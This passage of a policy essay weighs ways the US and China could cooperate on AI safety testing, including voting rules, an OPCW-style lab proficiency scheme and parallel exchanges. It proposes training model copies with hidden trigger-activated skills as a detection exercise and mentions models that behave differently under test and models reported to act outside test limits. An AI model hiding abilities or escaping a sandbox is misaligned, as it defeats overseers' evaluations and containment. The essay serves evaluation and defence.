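American and Chinese researchers have kept talking even when their governments have not. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019 and have held twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Private foundations pay for it, so a change of president does not end its funding. The two institutions have also written a glossary with American and Chinese definitions side by side, last updated in January 2026. The glossary would be a good starting point for anyone drafting a test of "loss of control".

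Some of these contacts now involve the companies directly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. Concordia has also tested DeepSeek's model at the company's request, so it has dealt with leading developers in both countries.

Unofficial experts could draft the less sensitive parts of a test, such as definitions and harmless practice questions. Getting governments to use the draft would be harder. China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, CAISI's parent body. It proposes that the dialogues appoint liaisons to NIST and TC260. In China, by contrast, many researchers work close to the state, and their foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether they are hearing a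 personal view or an official one.

A third country could supply the staff and premises, and Singapore is probably the best placed to do so. It has led several of the Network's exercises, and in 2025 it hosted a conference that produced a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. But the US is also in the Network, so Singapore would need to show that it could keep China's test questions from the other members. Britain has more testing experience, and its software is already used in Shanghai. But its institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, so Chinese officials may regard it as part of the American side.

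### Consensus or majority voting

The choice of voting rule matters only if countries besides the US and China vote. With only those two voting, a majority requires both, so either can block any decision.

ISO uses both approaches. Its committees look for consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points rather than unanimity. Countries then vote on the final draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries took part and all of them voted, it would take eleven votes against to block a standard, so the US or China would need ten allies to do it.

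When governments must all agree on a test's content, they tend to keep only what none of them objects to. This keeps out questions about Taiwan, but it may also remove good questions about pathogens or hacking if one government expects its models to do badly on them. Negotiators may have to describe a difficult subject vaguely to keep it in the test, which leaves testers to argue later about what "substantial help" means. Even the Network's members, who are mostly allies, did not say in their agreed points what a model should refuse.

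With majority voting, the authors can finish sooner and keep a question that both Washington and Beijing find embarrassing. But the content will tend to reflect the preferences of whichever side has more allies, and the losing side can ignore the test. If 39 countries support a biology test and China rejects it, no one will learn much from it about China's closed models.

A mix of unanimous and majority voting would suit a shared test better. The two governments could agree unanimously on the risk, the skills to measure and the number of questions on each skill. Specialists from several countries could then choose the questions by majority vote, before any model had answered them. Each government could veto the overall plan but not individual questions. It could still withdraw later, but it would have to explain why it was leaving a plan it had approved.

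### How chemical weapons laboratories take turns

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a useful way of stopping one country from controlling a test. Its inspectors need suspicious samples analysed by laboratories that other countries will trust, so the OPCW tests the laboratories and has approved some in both the US and China.

In each round, one laboratory prepares the samples. It might add small amounts of weapons-related chemicals to water or soil, along with harmless substances that make them harder to find. Other laboratories have about two weeks to identify the chemicals and report their evidence. Another laboratory marks the reports under the OPCW's supervision. The laboratories that prepare the samples and mark the reports do not compete in that round, and other laboratories do those jobs in later rounds.

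A laboratory that finds all the relevant chemicals gets an A, and one that misses a single chemical generally gets a B. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there, which discourages guessing. For approval, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. It also needs outside accreditation and must keep taking the tests.

Using three rounds reduces the role of luck. A good laboratory that gets an A 90% of the time and a B otherwise will meet the grade requirement about 97% of the time. A weaker one that gets an A only half the time and a B otherwise will meet it 50% of the time.

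AI testers could copy this with harmless abilities. A laboratory in Singapore could take several copies of an open-weight model and train some of them to hide a skill, such as solving one kind of number puzzle only when the user mentions a lighthouse. American and Chinese teams would have two weeks to say which copies had a hidden skill and what it was. A British laboratory would mark their reports. In the next round, a Chinese laboratory could prepare the models and an American one could mark the reports, with a cryptographic hash of the answer key published in advance.

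An exercise like this would give each government evidence of whether the other's testers were competent, without exposing dangerous knowledge. Several Chinese laboratories could enter, which would help China decide which one should be CAISI's counterpart. The comparison with chemistry is limited because a sample either contains a chemical or doesn't, while nobody has a complete list of what an advanced AI model can do. A laboratory that passed could also still run deliberately weak tests at home.

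### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan offers an alternative that does not need a joint author. In "AI safety in parallel", each country tests its models because it believes this protects its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments meet to exchange warnings about new threats and share methods of finding dangerous abilities. Unofficial dialogues handle the less sensitive subjects. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement from the talks as a bonus.

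The main advantage of this plan is that it can begin immediately, without a Chinese CAISI, a voting rule or a secure computer that both sides trust. It closely matches the exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected. Sheehan also argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume the rival does none, and feel more pressure to race.

The two countries have plenty to exchange. At Brookings in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test for loss of control, how to handle models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Sandboxes have become urgent for both countries because models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).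 A better sandbox protects outsiders and adds little or nothing to a model's abilities.

The two countries could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience testing for extreme risks, while Chinese regulators have spent years running compulsory registration and testing for a large industry. Sheehan thinks the US could learn from how China updates its technical standards, but does not want it to copy China's controls on speech.

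#### What a joint test would add

With parallel testing, each side has to judge the other's work mostly from conversation. Sheehan is probably right that officials can learn a lot that way, but a well-informed official could still describe tests that the companies ignore. A joint test would give both sides scores they could compare.

Common tests would also address what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal looks for the least restrictive model in either country. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Chan recommends shared definitions of high-risk uses and common, non-binding guidelines. Two governments could follow such guidelines and still set very different standards in practice. A common set of questions would show where those standards differed.

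A joint test becomes more important if the two countries ever want to limit AI development, because they could not verify a limit on a dangerous ability without agreeing on how to measure it. Beall (2025) told a US congressional committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal might be possible if the two sides could verify it. Parallel talks might eventually produce an agreement on measurement, but they could also go on for years without anyone having to compare results.

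#### The case against both

A sceptic can object that both plans help an opponent. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, making Chinese laboratories more competent in any way is a mistake. This is a good reason to withhold the best hacking prompts but a weak one to withhold a better sandbox, since a Chinese model that escapes may attack American computers.

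The talks have sceptics in China too. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest, and Sheehan says the US should walk away if China offers safety work in return for chips. But the first AI dialogue was part of the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry said the follow-up would be too, according to Global Times. Each side therefore has grounds to suspect that the other is using safety talks to bargain over trade.

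Time is another problem. Asia Society expects the official process to take at least one to two years, and it will probably produce a loose set of technical channels and confidence-building measures. Leading companies now release new models every few weeks, so a biology test might be too easy by the time two delegations agreed on it. Parallel exchanges are quicker, but officials could still spend months approving the release of a method that the other side had already worked out.

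The most serious objection is that good tests may not change what anyone does. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, and the June executive order only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. In China, the regulator that can stop a launch has concentrated on political content. The two governments could hold meetings, or even publish identical scores, while companies released the same models on the same dates as they would have without the tests, which might reassure the public without making it any safer.

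This objection is hard to answer for a joint test, which would be expensive and would look reassuring. It is weaker against parallel exchanges, because a company can use a better sandbox or a more reliable grader without waiting for a regulator. An OPCW-style exercise would also be fairly cheap, but the people who found a dangerous ability would still depend on somebody else to act.
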